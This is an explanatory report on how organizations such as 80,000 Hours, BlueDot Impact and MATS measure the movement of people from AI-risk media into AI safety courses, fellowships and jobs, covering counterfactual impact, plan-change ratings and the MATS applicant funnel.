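# Measuring how many people move from AI risk media into safety courses, fellowships and jobs

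## How people get from AI risk media to a job in AI safety

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The risks it addresses include AI systems that seek power against human wishes, small groups that use AI to take control of a country, and AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice nonprofit that ranks these risks as the most pressing in the world, estimates that only a few thousand people work in AI safety.

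Several organizations are trying to enlarge the AI safety workforce, and one of their main tools is media, such as YouTube documentaries, long podcast interviews, books and websites. A minority of the audience goes on to take a course, win a fellowship (a fixed-term research post, usually with a stipend and a mentor) or get a job. Staff and funders want to know how many people do this and whether the media helped lead them there. They use the marketing term "conversion" for each move from one stage to the next, such as from viewer to applicant or from course graduate to employee.

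AI safety jobs vary widely. Some researchers study the inner workings of AI models to explain their behavior (interpretability). Others design safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them (AI control), or build tests for dangerous abilities. Other people work in forecasting, government policy, computer security and biosecurity. Recruiting and training people for the field also counts, and MATS, a research fellowship, opened a track for founders and "field-builders" in 2026. A course graduate who takes a job with a course provider can therefore appear in the figures as a success.

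### Three organizations

Much of the published evidence comes from three organizations, which work at different points along the path.

80,000 Hours, which began at Oxford in 2011 and has more than 50 full-time staff, offers free career guides, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice. Since 2025 it has also published long documentary videos on a YouTube channel, *AI in Context*. By early 2026 its website had reached over 10 million readers, people had listened to 1.8 million hours of its podcast, and its advisors had spoken to more than 7,500 people. Over 3,000 people have told its staff that they changed their career plans because of 80,000 Hours.

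BlueDot Impact runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, with live group discussions. It grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists a staff of 20, more than 10,000 people trained and $71 million raised. The organization also gives grants, including some to people leaving other careers to work in AI safety.

MATS matches each fellow with one or more experienced researchers for 10 to 12 weeks of full-time work in Berkeley or London. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. Its summer 2026 cohort, the largest up to then, had room for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS. In January 2026, MATS said it had supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021.

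### The usual stages

People start as anonymous members of an audience. 80,000 Hours reported in 2026 that the first *AI in Context* video had passed 10 million views, but one person can account for several views, and many people leave after a few minutes. People become subscribers or visitors when they leave a trace, such as an email address or a website visit. 80,000 Hours had about 562,500 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024 (80,000 Hours, 2025).

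The next stage is course applicant, when a person fills in a form that gives an organization their name and some background. Those who are accepted and finish the course are course graduates. Some of them become fellowship applicants, which takes much more work. MATS, for example, begins with a general application and, depending on the research area, may add interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples. The few who are accepted become fellows, and the last stage is employee.

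People who run these programs call the sequence a funnel because the number of people shrinks at every step, but they divide it into different steps. ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, places itself between the course and the fellowship. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, and want to move on to a fellowship, a job or their own project. 80,000 Hours describes its work in broader stages. Its staff try to reach people, explain why and how to work on AI, help them into roles, and then keep them up to date so that they can change their plans.

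### One person in three tallies

In an invented example, Ruth, a database engineer in Leeds, watches an *AI in Context* video in January after YouTube recommends it. In March she hears a podcast interview with a MATS director. She takes a BlueDot course over the summer, finds the MATS fellowship on the 80,000 Hours job board in the autumn, and gets in. The following year an AI safety nonprofit in London hires her.

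Ruth has made several conversions. To say how common any of them is, an organization needs a stage rate, which is the share of people at one stage who reach the next. The rate depends on which group is used as the denominator. Suppose that 1,000 people applied for Ruth's course, 400 got places, 300 finished and 30 of those applied for a fellowship. Those 30 people are 10% of graduates, 7.5% of people admitted and 3% of course applicants. An organization could correctly publish any of these rates.

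Published figures often leave unclear how many people to count as students. BlueDot Impact's history gives 3,500 people trained in 2024, but its *AI Safety Course Application Reviewer*, a job advert from February 2025, refers to a graduate community of "over 2,000". The advert may exclude biosecurity students or people who started a course but did not finish it, or its number may be out of date. This difference would have to be explained before calculating what share of BlueDot's students go on to work in the field.

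The same advert lists 10,000 unique visitors a month to the course website and 200 to 300 applications "in total", but doesn't give the period for the applications. If they arrived weekly, there was about one application for every ten visitors. If they arrived monthly, the rate was 2% or 3%. Weekly seems more likely, because BlueDot expected to spend five to seven hours a week reviewing applications at two to three minutes each, which is enough time for 100 to 210. Still, an outsider's estimate of the application rate could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

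Attribution means assigning Ruth's job to the video, podcast, course or person that led to it. The easiest way is to ask her. If the BlueDot form has a question such as "How did you hear about us?", she might write "a YouTube video". On the MATS form she might write "80,000 Hours job board" or name the podcast. Each answer is a self-reported source, and it may be honest but incomplete.

All three organizations can count Ruth as a success, though the field has gained only one person. 80,000 Hours can count her as a job-board placement, and also as a changed career plan if she answers its survey and credits the video. BlueDot can count her as a graduate who now works on AI safety, and MATS can count her among its alumni in the field. Similar overlap already occurs with real people. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) includes places on the MATS fellowship in its placement totals, and everyone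 in such a place is also a MATS fellow.

These tallies don't show what would have happened to Ruth without the video, the course or the fellowship. The difference between this counterfactual and what did happen is the counterfactual impact. Perhaps a colleague was about to lend her a book on AI risk, and she would have taken the same course four months later. In that case the video gave the field four extra months of one engineer's work, even if Ruth sincerely says that it changed her life. If nothing else would ever have reached her, the video's effect could be her whole career. The impact is smaller if the London nonprofit would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good.

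The organizations' own counts vary in how close they come to measuring counterfactual impact rather than just attribution. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who took up opportunities in 2024 that they had found on its job board. This count measures attribution, since many of them might have found the same vacancy elsewhere. 80,000 Hours used a stricter test for its headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates. Its staff counted 15 people hired in roughly the first half of 2025 whom the employer was not otherwise considering and who had not applied by another route. This is better evidence that the service made a difference to the employer, but it doesn't account for what the candidates would have done otherwise, which might have been to take another job in AI safety.

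Surveys of former participants have the same problem. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 replies to a 2025 survey, cautions that alumni's accounts of what MATS did for them are subjective and that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply.

### Who uses the figures

Funders use impact data to decide which programs to keep funding. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. When it asked readers to answer its yearly impact survey, 80,000 Hours said its staff and donors needed the answers to judge which programs to continue or expand.

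Program staff use these measurements to reallocate money and people. From the start of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertising and on sponsoring YouTube creators. The results had generally met or beaten expectations, but an internal analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting the most promising users cheaply enough. The organization cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. In the second half of 2025, newsletter growth slowed and website visits fell, which 80,000 Hours reported without alarm. The cut would look like a mistake if judged by subscribers alone, but it was sensible given what staff believed about later stages. Outsiders cannot check how the internal analysis decided who was promising.

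MATS faces a similar choice about where to advertise. It sponsors *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast about AI hosted by Nathan Labenz, who has also interviewed MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. In that episode, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Labenz says that the interview is not part of the sponsorship, and that he is a small donor to MATS and has recommended it to a larger fund. If Ruth wrote "podcast" on her application, MATS still wouldn't know whether the paid message or the unpaid interview had reached her.

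Video makers have the least data on what their audience does afterward. Messinger (2025), head of the 80,000 Hours video program, writes in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that her team can count views and watch hours but lacks good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what people do. The team wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but was not sure what to ask them to do. In a January 2026 reply to a reader who had asked what the team was evaluating for, she agreed that it had not yet worked out an end metric and called this its biggest open question. Besides career changes, the program aims to raise the standing of certain ideas and to motivate people to act, so a count of hires would miss some successes, such as a viewer who writes to a legislator but keeps her old job.

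People who fund other people's videos face the same uncertainty. BlueDot Impact offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to journalists, writers and creators who help the public understand AI and biological risks. Its staff must choose among grant applicants whose audiences differ in size and, presumably, in how likely their members are to apply for a course.

### Why the funnel is a simplification

People do not have to go through the stages in order, and many skip some. MATS does not require experience in AI safety. In its call for the winter 2027 cohort, it said it looks for people whom traditional pipelines might overlook, including technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning. A physicist could go from a podcast to a fellowship without taking a course in between. BlueDot Impact strongly recommends taking its introductory course before its technical one, but does not require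 it.

Others seem to bypass the funnel. In an August 2026 advertisement for jobs on its headhunting team, 80,000 Hours said that roughly half the people hired for roles it had run searches for had never been in its database, a striking share for an organization with such a large audience. The media may still have reached these people, since someone can watch every video on a channel without giving a name, but a count built from the organization's own records would leave them out.

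The order can also be reversed. 80,000 Hours announced its first *AI in Context* video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, and Messinger notes that many of the earliest viewers came from it, so they were already subscribers. People who already work in AI safety also listen to podcasts about it, and their hours are counted in the same total as newcomers' hours. Some people repeat a stage by taking a second course or staying at MATS for the extension.

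Dividing this year's new hires by this year's viewers does not give the chance that a viewer will end up with a job in AI safety, because some of the hires never watched anything and some of the viewers already worked in the field. Measuring the true rate would require following the same people from the video onward, but almost nobody has viewers' names at that stage.

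## Deciding which career changes count: 80,000 Hours

Nobody can track named viewers after they watch a video, so 80,000 Hours staff ask people who have already changed their plans whether the organization influenced the change, and then decide which answers to count. They have done this for more than a decade and have published much of the detail, but they have changed the counting rules several times, so totals from different years are hard to compare.

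### The first definitions

Early on, 80,000 Hours defined a "significant plan change" as a 20% shift in someone's plans that was plausibly attributable to the organisation. By December 2013 staff had collected 107 cases, more than 60 of them through a survey and the rest through coaching, according to 80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*.

The short definition in 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) counted anyone who told staff that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change the career they intended to pursue, in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact, meaning the good their career would do. The definition included no percentage. The total under it was 453 at the end of 2015. People judged for themselves both what had caused the change and whether it would increase their impact, and the new career could still be a plan. Ruth,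 the invented engineer from Leeds, could have counted in January if she had written in after the video to say she was going to leave databases for AI safety.

80,000 Hours' total reached 188 significant plan changes after a survey in which 85 of 217 respondents said they had significantly changed their plans because of the organization. Staff excluded 13 people they had already recorded the year before and 18 who did not meet the criteria, leaving 54. Most of the 18 had given vague answers or mentioned only an intention to shift in the future. *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* adds that some of them would probably have qualified if staff had asked for more detail.

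The count also depended on whom staff were in touch with. According to 80,000 Hours' *End of year update on plan changes*, staff learned of 29% of their 2016 results (weighted by expected impact) through workshops and coaching, and another 13% by emailing individual users. Online tools accounted for 30%, and the two impact surveys together for 17%. Someone who had only read a few articles had fewer chances to be counted.

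### Ratings from 1 to 1000

In an appendix to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours said it now counted a plan change as significant if the person said they had shifted their career plans because of the organisation and expected to have more impact as a result. A simple count would give a student who switches majors the same weight as a researcher who takes a senior job in AI safety, so staff also rated each change 1, 10, 100 or 1000 by the counterfactual impact they expected from it. They considered how likely the change was to have happened anyway and how much it raised the person's impact. Ratings could also be negative.

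| Rating | Typical cases in 2018 |
|---|---|
| 1 | A pledge to give part of one's income to charity; a switch of university major; a 10% chance of a change worth 10 |
| 10 | A junior job at an effective altruism nonprofit; graduate school with AI safety as the goal; roughly a 10% chance of a change worth 100 |
| 100 | A job as an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; a management job at an effective altruism nonprofit; a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year, with plans to donate |
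| 1000 | Similar to a 100, but with about ten times the impact (one case) |

(Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of it.)

Each plan change earned points equal to its rating, and staff called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes". They meant to value ten changes rated 10 about as much as one rated 100. They originally intended a 100 to represent $1 million to $10 million of value for the problems they prioritized, though they acknowledged many difficulties with putting it in dollars.

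For most career changes, 80,000 Hours relied on a survey answer or a conversation with an advisor. For the most valuable ones, staff interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and typically asked relevant organizations and donors to estimate the value of the move. If someone had gone into AI safety research, for example, staff would ask a couple of researchers in the field to guess the person's potential. The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reports that donors and researchers typically valued getting someone into such a position one to three years sooner at more than $1 million in extra donations.

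These outside estimates helped staff check one half of the rating, the value of the new job, but helped much less with the other half, whether the person would have got there anyway. For that, staff relied heavily on the person's own account, which can be complicated. One case study concerns Caleb W., a New Zealand government policy advisor. The advice may well have improved his career, but he had already decided to work on reducing existential risk when he asked for it in 2017. He then entered a highly ranked security studies program at Georgetown University, and put the chance that he would be on that path without 80,000 Hours at below 50%. Otherwise, he thought, he would probably be taking a less prestigious master's degree in New Zealand or still working in government there, with the same long-term aim.

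### How much one person can weigh

Suppose staff record 100 career changes rated 1, five rated 10 and one rated 100 in one year. These total 100 + 50 + 100 = 250 points, 40% of which come from the person whose change was rated 100. If staff later learn that she would have taken the job anyway, the count of people falls from 106 to 105, while the points fall from 250 to 150.

The real totals were at least as lopsided.

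| Year | Rated 1 | Rated 10 | Rated 100 | Rated 1000 | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| 2014 | 57 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 266 |
| 2015 | 144 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 614 |
| 2016 | 653 | 16 | 3 | 0 | 1,084 |
| 2017 | 632 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 2,211 |
| 2018 | 487 | 38 | 10 | 0 | 1,713 |
| All years | 1,986 | 133 | 20 | 1 | 5,981 |

In 2018 ten people supplied more than half of the points. The fall in points that year also came down to one person, because 2017 had included the only change ever rated 1000. 80,000 Hours calculated that without this change the total would have grown by 28%. (Subtracting 1,000 points from the 2017 total gives 41%. The reason for the difference is unclear, but either way a fall becomes a rise.)

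The totals also depended on the weights. Staff thought an average change rated 1 was worth less than a hundredth of one rated 100, so they also published totals using weights they thought were more accurate: 0.7, 10, 150 and 2,000. With these weights, the points more than tripled from 2016 to 2017 instead of doubling. The invented tally above would come to 270 points, with 56% from one person.

80,000 Hours had good reasons for weighting people so unequally. Its 2026 strategy still assumes that career impact is often "heavy-tailed" in the most important areas, with a few people accounting for a large share of the good done. If so, a plain headcount would lead staff to pursue many small changes. The points had already had this effect to some extent. For 2017, staff had set a target of tripling the points while concentrating on changes rated 10, but the projects on their list were better suited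 to producing changes rated 1, and they had to drop the target halfway through the year. They then added the 100 and 1000 buckets. With these heavier weights, a judgment about one career could change the total by a third or more.

### Intentions, delays and reversals

Staff might give a 1 or 10 to someone who had only changed her intentions, but typically wanted evidence that she had followed through before giving a 100. They also deliberately underrated uncertain cases at first and raised the ratings later. Someone they coached in 2013 might get a 1 in 2014 and a 10 in 2015. She would appear in both columns of the table, so the columns add up to somewhat more than the number of people.

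On average, it took about a year for a newsletter subscriber to report any plan change, and another two years for staff to record a change rated 100. As 80,000 Hours pointed out, most of the credit for the ten top changes of 2018 therefore belonged to work in earlier years. To estimate how much of a year's total came from earlier work, its staff guessed how many points it would gain in 2018 if they cut the organization to one person who kept the website running and went on recording plan changes. Their guess was about 1,100 points, and the actual total was 1,713. On that guess, roughly a third of the year's points depended on the year's work, though the same work would also produce results later.

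Advising in 2014–2016 had produced about 1.0 point per hour by the end of 2018, compared with about 0.7 for advising from June to December 2017 and about 0.3 for advising in 2018. Staff thought the later figures were lower mainly because those groups had had less time to change careers. When they compared groups after equal periods, using data collected since the summer of 2017, they saw no clear trend, but the samples were small and dominated by a few outliers.

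Some changes in the totals came from how staff tracked and rated career changes. Staff removed several prominent survey appeals from the website in 2018, and 3,909 people filled in an impact survey that year, down from 6,680. The number of career changes rated 1 fell by about a quarter, and 80,000 Hours thought weaker tracking was the main cause. Staff also stopped rating every survey response carefully. They read them all quickly, marked the likely 10s, and estimated the number of 1s from a random sample of the rest. In the same year they unintentionally raised their standard for a 10, which they estimated lowered that count by about 20%.

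Plans also fell through. By the end of 2018 staff had downgraded nine changes formerly rated 10, and had recorded five in which they thought they had made someone's impact worse. They suspected there were more, and added survey questions that asked directly about harm. Staff can rate a change only on what they know at the time, and harm may surface later. 80,000 Hours later admitted that, in a call before 2019, an advisor was too optimistic about the risks of some biology research. The person went on to publish work that they came to regret because it might help others develop dangerous technologies. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* also covers Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom the website had held up as a positive example of earning money to give away. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, staff removed most references to him.

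People who followed an advisor's suggestion could end up on a path that 80,000 Hours no longer recommended. In early 2018, after talking to people in the field, staff raised the bar for recommending technical AI safety research. By then, some of the people they had advised in 2017 were following the old recommendation. Staff thought these people still had good alternatives, such as AI policy, and were not sure enough of the new advice to tell them to switch.

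### The funder's follow-up

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), 80,000 Hours' main funder, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in the 2018 review. She asked them in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for the organization than its staff had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organization's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two.

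80,000 Hours called this its most important mistake of 2019. When staff reviewed their records, five changes that they had rated 100 or above no longer met the standard. They had recorded 21 changes with that rating by the end of 2018, so if all five were among them, nearly a quarter of the most important cases no longer qualified.

Staff concluded that they had been too quick to believe in "trajectory changes", in which someone's career takes a long-term direction it would not otherwise have taken. They had been especially credulous about people with existing ties to the effective altruism community, which often helps its members change careers without 80,000 Hours. For people who would have made the move later, staff had counted the time gained but had not properly allowed for what those people would have learned in the meantime. If Ruth joins the London nonprofit a year sooner, the field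 gains a year of her work but loses what she would have learned in another year as a database engineer.

The people Cotra spoke to may have been sincere the first time, and her questions made them think about the book, friend or conference that might have had the same effect. But her estimate came from the most prominent cases, and the same factor may not apply to the hundreds of changes rated 1. Many of those were small decisions that people reported in a survey, and their error could be larger or smaller.

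The points system also had practical problems. 80,000 Hours had put considerable effort into it, but found that many donors did not consider it useful and that staff often could not use it to set priorities.

### Two replacements

In 2019, 80,000 Hours staff spent about one full-time year of work creating two new systems. One was an in-depth evaluation of the top plan changes, which produced a figure in "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", or DIPYs. Judging by the name, the figure counts years of work at the height of a career, weighted by impact and discounted, presumably so that earlier work counts for more. A measure in years can in principle distinguish someone who started two years sooner from someone who would otherwise never have started.

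DIPYs did not make comparisons over time much easier. A discussion of the *80,000 Hours Nov 2020 annual review* quotes the DIPYs that advising produced per full-time advisor: 41.5 for 2016, 10.5 for 2017, 3.6 for 2018 and 4.0 for 2019. The 2016 figure rests on only a fifth of one full-time advisor's time, apparently about 100 calls, so it represents about eight DIPYs in all. If the advising hours recorded for that year were too low, the rate was too high. Staff offered several guesses about why 2017 had gone so well. Readers had spent six times as many hours on the website as in 2015, which may have brought in a new audience, and the main advisor that year might have been unusually good. Advisors had also pushed AI safety more forcefully in 2017, and 80,000 Hours thought it had probably pushed some people too hard. Such pressure can raise a count of career changes, at least until the people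 involved change their minds.

The other new system was the criteria-based plan change, which staff wanted to be quicker to rate, more consistent between raters and more transparent to donors. In the 2022 user survey, a person qualified if they had taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. This was stricter than the earlier definitions in one respect, because intending to change was no longer enough. But it was fairly generous, because people could qualify while thinking it 70% likely that they would have made the same move anyway.

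In that survey, 1,021 respondents said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff identified 266 of them as criteria-based plan changes. Based on the organization's influence and the promise of the new career, they considered 69 of the 266 moderately impressive and 19 the most impressive. Which of these numbers to report depends on the question. If all 266 people had been exactly at the 30% threshold, and had judged the influence correctly, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of the moves. The true figure would be higher if people were above the threshold, and lower if they overestimated the influence, as some of the people Cotra questioned had.

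According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the same survey, 61% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had influenced their careers most, and 59% said the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism community, had also influenced their career plans.

Brenton Mayer, who ran impact evaluation until late 2022, later described the problems with the measures in replies to readers of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022. He had wanted a single figure that the organization could use the way a company uses revenue, but never found one strong enough. DIPYs came closest, but they lagged by years, took hundreds of hours to compile, and captured only a small fraction of the organization's impact. They also required many judgment calls. Different raters often disagreed, and the same rater could reach a different judgment later. Most DIPYs came from case studies in which 80,000 Hours staff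 asked the questions, so people might have said what they thought the staff wanted to hear. Staff could not publish the case studies, so nobody outside the organization could check them.

Mayer weighed several kinds of evidence together: surveys by Open Philanthropy and of the effective altruism community, the organization's own user survey, the case studies, data on how people used its services, and impressions of the quality of its work. This is probably more accurate than relying on one flawed total, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether 80,000 Hours is changing more careers than it did five years ago.

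### Three totals that do not fit together

By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours staff had made more than 2,100 positive ratings of plan changes, counting some people more than once. At the end of 2022 the organization reported a total of 604 plan changes, which it defined as major decisions, such as taking a job or switching causes, that people said they might not have made without it. By 2026 its tally of self-reported changes had passed 3,000. Past plan changes do not disappear, so the drop to 604 must come mainly from a stricter rule, and much of the later rise presumably comes from a looser one.

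80,000 Hours also estimated that the true number at the end of 2022 was closer to 2,000, because it hears about only some of the people it influences. Its figures therefore overstate its influence on some of the known cases and leave out the unknown ones, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. People who feel that an organization changed their life are probably the most likely to tell it so. If so, the missing 1,400 would be weaker cases on average than the 604.

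### From changed plans to filled jobs

The published reviews have become shorter. Mayer put the 2019 review at 109 pages, the 2020 review at 42 and the review of 2021 and 2022 at 14, not counting appendices. 80,000 Hours described its next review, which ran to mid-2025, as a minimal version and warned that its brevity had made it more positive. That review gave no total for plan changes and only linked to a few stories, including one about Katie Hearsum, who also chairs the board of the charity that holds the organization's donations. The organization has since published shorter updates every six months, according to 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*. Staff still evaluate impact centrally, and the organization hired a strategic analysis lead in 2025, so 80,000 Hours may have better evidence than it publishes.

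80,000 Hours now gives job placements much of the attention it used to give plan changes. In the second half of 2025, staff surveyed 91 organizations that hire through the job board and learned of about 181 new placements. The board had supplied about 21% of the top candidates at the 45 employers that gave usable answers. Employers also received more weak applicants from the board than in 2024. The headhunting service ran 491 searches between its 2023 restart and mid-2025. Staff knew of 24 placements in which the service had made some difference to the search, or about one for every 20 searches.

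Placements are a useful unit because they have already happened and employers can confirm them, so staff do not have to guess at someone's future. But a placement need not be a career change. An AI safety researcher who finds her next AI safety job on the job board counts as a placement, even though her plans have not changed. A viewer who leaves accountancy after watching a video and finds a safety job through a friend does not count, although the old measures tried to capture this kind of change. The move to placements has therefore made the published record less useful for measuring how media affect careers.

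### Impact per staff member

80,000 Hours grew from about 15 full-time staff and contractors in 2020 to about 37 in 2024, and its costs rose from $3.15 million to $10.38 million. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported that between 2020 and 2022 podcast listening doubled, while one-to-one calls and clicks on job vacancies both tripled. The table in the next review shows a fivefold rise in calls over the same period, from 284 to 1,423. The review notes that changes in tracking had altered some older figures.

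In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours guessed that its impact per staff member was still falling each year. Mayer confirmed this in his replies but said that staff were not sure by how much. He thought that marketing was significantly less effective per dollar than the organization's other work, though not necessarily per staff member. When a reader asked in 2023 why staff numbers had risen by about 35% while most of the headline measures had barely moved, staff replied that some of the new people worked on internal systems, that better articles would not necessarily lead to more hours of reading, and that total impact can grow a good deal while each new person adds less than the last.

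This defense is correct but incomplete. One would expect returns to fall as an organization grows, and that would be a reason to stop hiring only if the next person added less than the same money could do elsewhere. To find out, 80,000 Hours would need to have measured career changes the same way for several years, and it has not. Staff updated their 2020 cost-effectiveness analysis, but only roughly and internally. Mayer said donors and potential recruits tended to give such analyses little weight or preferred to do their own.

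The nearest substitute is audience time. Total hours of engagement with the website, podcast and other media rose by 30% between 2022 and 2024 while staff numbers rose by 53%, so hours per staff member fell from about 18,500 to about 15,700. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' announcement calculated that the cost per hour had risen from $14.90 to $18. In 2025, mostly because of video, engagement passed double the previous year's total well before the year ended, so by this measure returns were no longer falling. It is too early to know whether the new hours lead to as many career changes as the old ones, because career changes follow with a lag of about three years.

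### The 2025 change of focus

In early 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable intellectual work. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it had also covered subjects such as global health, animal welfare and nuclear war. Its main reasons, given in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, were that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that time to influence the laws and norms around it was limited, and that too few people were working on the risks.

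Each program changed by a different amount. About 40% of the main podcast episodes in the previous two years had been about AI, and staff expected this to rise to about 80%. The website would stop publishing new articles on other subjects but keep the old ones up. Headhunting had already concentrated on AI, and advising had favored people interested in AI risk for several years, so both changed less. The job board would still list jobs outside AI, but with a slightly higher bar, according to 80,000 Hours' *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*.

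The change of focus makes the older totals a poor baseline for counts of people entering AI safety after 2025, even if the definition of a plan change stays the same. About a quarter of the changes rated 1 in 2018 were charitable pledges, and some of the highest ratings went to people who planned to earn money and give it away. A rise in AI careers among podcast listeners after 2025 could mean that the episodes had become more persuasive, or only that more of them were about AI. It is also unclear whether to count people who read an old article on the website and go into, say, animal welfare. They would once have counted as successes, and 80,000 Hours still says it is willing to change its priorities if the evidence changes.

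Expectations about AI also affect the value of a slow career change. When 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service in 2021, early data had suggested that headhunting was less cost-effective than advising. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because staff had come to think that transformative AI might arrive soon, which made programs with quick results more attractive. The 2025 announcement originally referred to AGI by 2030. In early 2026 staff changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. If a student finds the podcast in 2026 and takes three years to reach a job in AI safety, she will have one year in the job before AGI if it arrives in 2030, and six if it arrives in 2035. Any measure that tries to adjust for impact would have to rate her plan change differently in the two cases.

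## Counting applicants at each stage: the MATS fellowship

80,000 Hours staff had to judge whether a career had really changed, whereas MATS applications are easier to count because a person either submits one or doesn't. The figures for MATS are also unusually detailed, covering most of the steps from application form to offer. Even so, the acceptance rate for one cohort with 126 offers can be 1.4%, 5.7% or 15.7%, depending on the denominator.

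### Where the numbers come from

The most detailed figures appear in *MATS fellow selection* (10 May 2026), a set of 31 short analyses of five cohorts. It lists no author and is on a general-purpose web host instead of MATS's own site. MATS does not appear to have publicly linked to it or endorsed it.

It is still very probably internal work. The analyses use application records, mentors' ratings of fellows and replies to an alumni survey, which an outsider would be unlikely to have. In *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions*, the author thanks a colleague named Sanyu for noticing a fault in the application form, and MATS's staff page lists Sanyu Rajakumar as running the application process. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* cites a memo by Chris Ackerman, a research manager at MATS. Notes such as "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI coding assistant did much of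 the writing.

The written takeaways are less reliable than the tables and sometimes contradict them. According to the text of *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but the table shows a fall from 44% to 35%. The text also describes a modest fall in the share with doctorates, but in the table this share rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then drops to 8% in summer 2026. The education categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing, and many of them may have doctorates. According to the text of *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the lowest-scoring three-fifths of applicants "essentially never" reached the last stage, but the table shows chances of between 16% and 31%.

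Most of the basic totals agree with one another, and the cohort size matches what MATS announced. The totals are good enough to show how a funnel works, but MATS has not confirmed them, so its own reports are a better source for any figure they include.

### The summer 2026 funnel

MATS groups its research into broad tracks, such as empirical or theory. Each track contains several streams, each made up of one mentor or a few who share a research agenda. In summer 2026, applicants first described their background and motivation and chose their tracks. A language model then screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

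At stage 2, a language model scored the remaining applications. On the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. An applicant's research score fell by up to 40% if their experience was far from the work of the streams. Roughly the top 600 applied to particular streams in stage 3. Mentors could then invite them to interviews or work tests, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted.

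*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of people left at each point. The last row comes from *Stream–applicant matching*.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | n/a | 100% |
| Passed stage 1 | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached stage 3 | 804 | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 64.6% | 23.6% |
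| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 36.4% | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 66.7% | 5.7% |
| Accepted an offer | 108 | 85.7% | 4.9% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the stage rates up to that point. For an offer, that is 0.904 × 0.404 × 0.646 × 0.364 × 0.667, or about 0.057. The stage rates help show where people leave the process, while the last column is more useful to someone deciding whether to apply.

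Mentors ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the waitlist. The original table lists the waitlist as 50% of the previous stage because it divides 63 by 126, which treats the waitlist as a stage after offers. Both groups came from the 189 ranked people, so the correct rate is 63 out of 189, or a third.

Counting offers doesn't give the number of fellows either. MATS had announced 120 fellows, but 108 people had accepted offers at the time of the analysis, about three weeks before the program began. MATS may have filled the other places from the waitlist or by another route.

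Some of the stage rates also reflect decisions that MATS made in advance. About 40% of the people who passed stage 1 reached stage 3, largely because MATS had decided how many applications mentors could reasonably read, so roughly the same number would have gone through even if every applicant had been much stronger.

### How many people reached stage 3?

The table has 804 people at stage 3. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* has 1,059, counting everyone who applied to at least one stream. The same 189 ranked applicants are 23.5% of the first group and 17.8% of the second. The written takeaway puts the rate at about 30%, which matches neither. On the empirical track, the stage 3 count is 638 in one place and 791 in another, though the number ranked is 147 in both.

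Part of the difference may come from people who did not follow the normal route. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three exceptions for the empirical track. Fourteen people reached stage 3 through a very high score on a coding test, and 133 because a language model had recommended them for particular streams. Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process, had 23 trainees among the applicants. Fourteen of them failed stage 2, but eight of those 14 were still ranked by a stream. The applicants therefore do not form a simple funnel, in which everyone at one stage has passed the stage before.

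The acceptance rate also depends on whether you count people or stream applications. In summer 2026, applicants could apply to as many streams as they liked. The 1,059 people applied to about eight each on average, for a total of nearly 8,900 stream applications. The 126 offers are 1.4% of those applications, 11.9% of the people who made them and 15.7% of the 804. If Ruth, the invented engineer, applies to eight streams and gets one offer, her success rate is 100% if you count people and 12.5% if you count applications.

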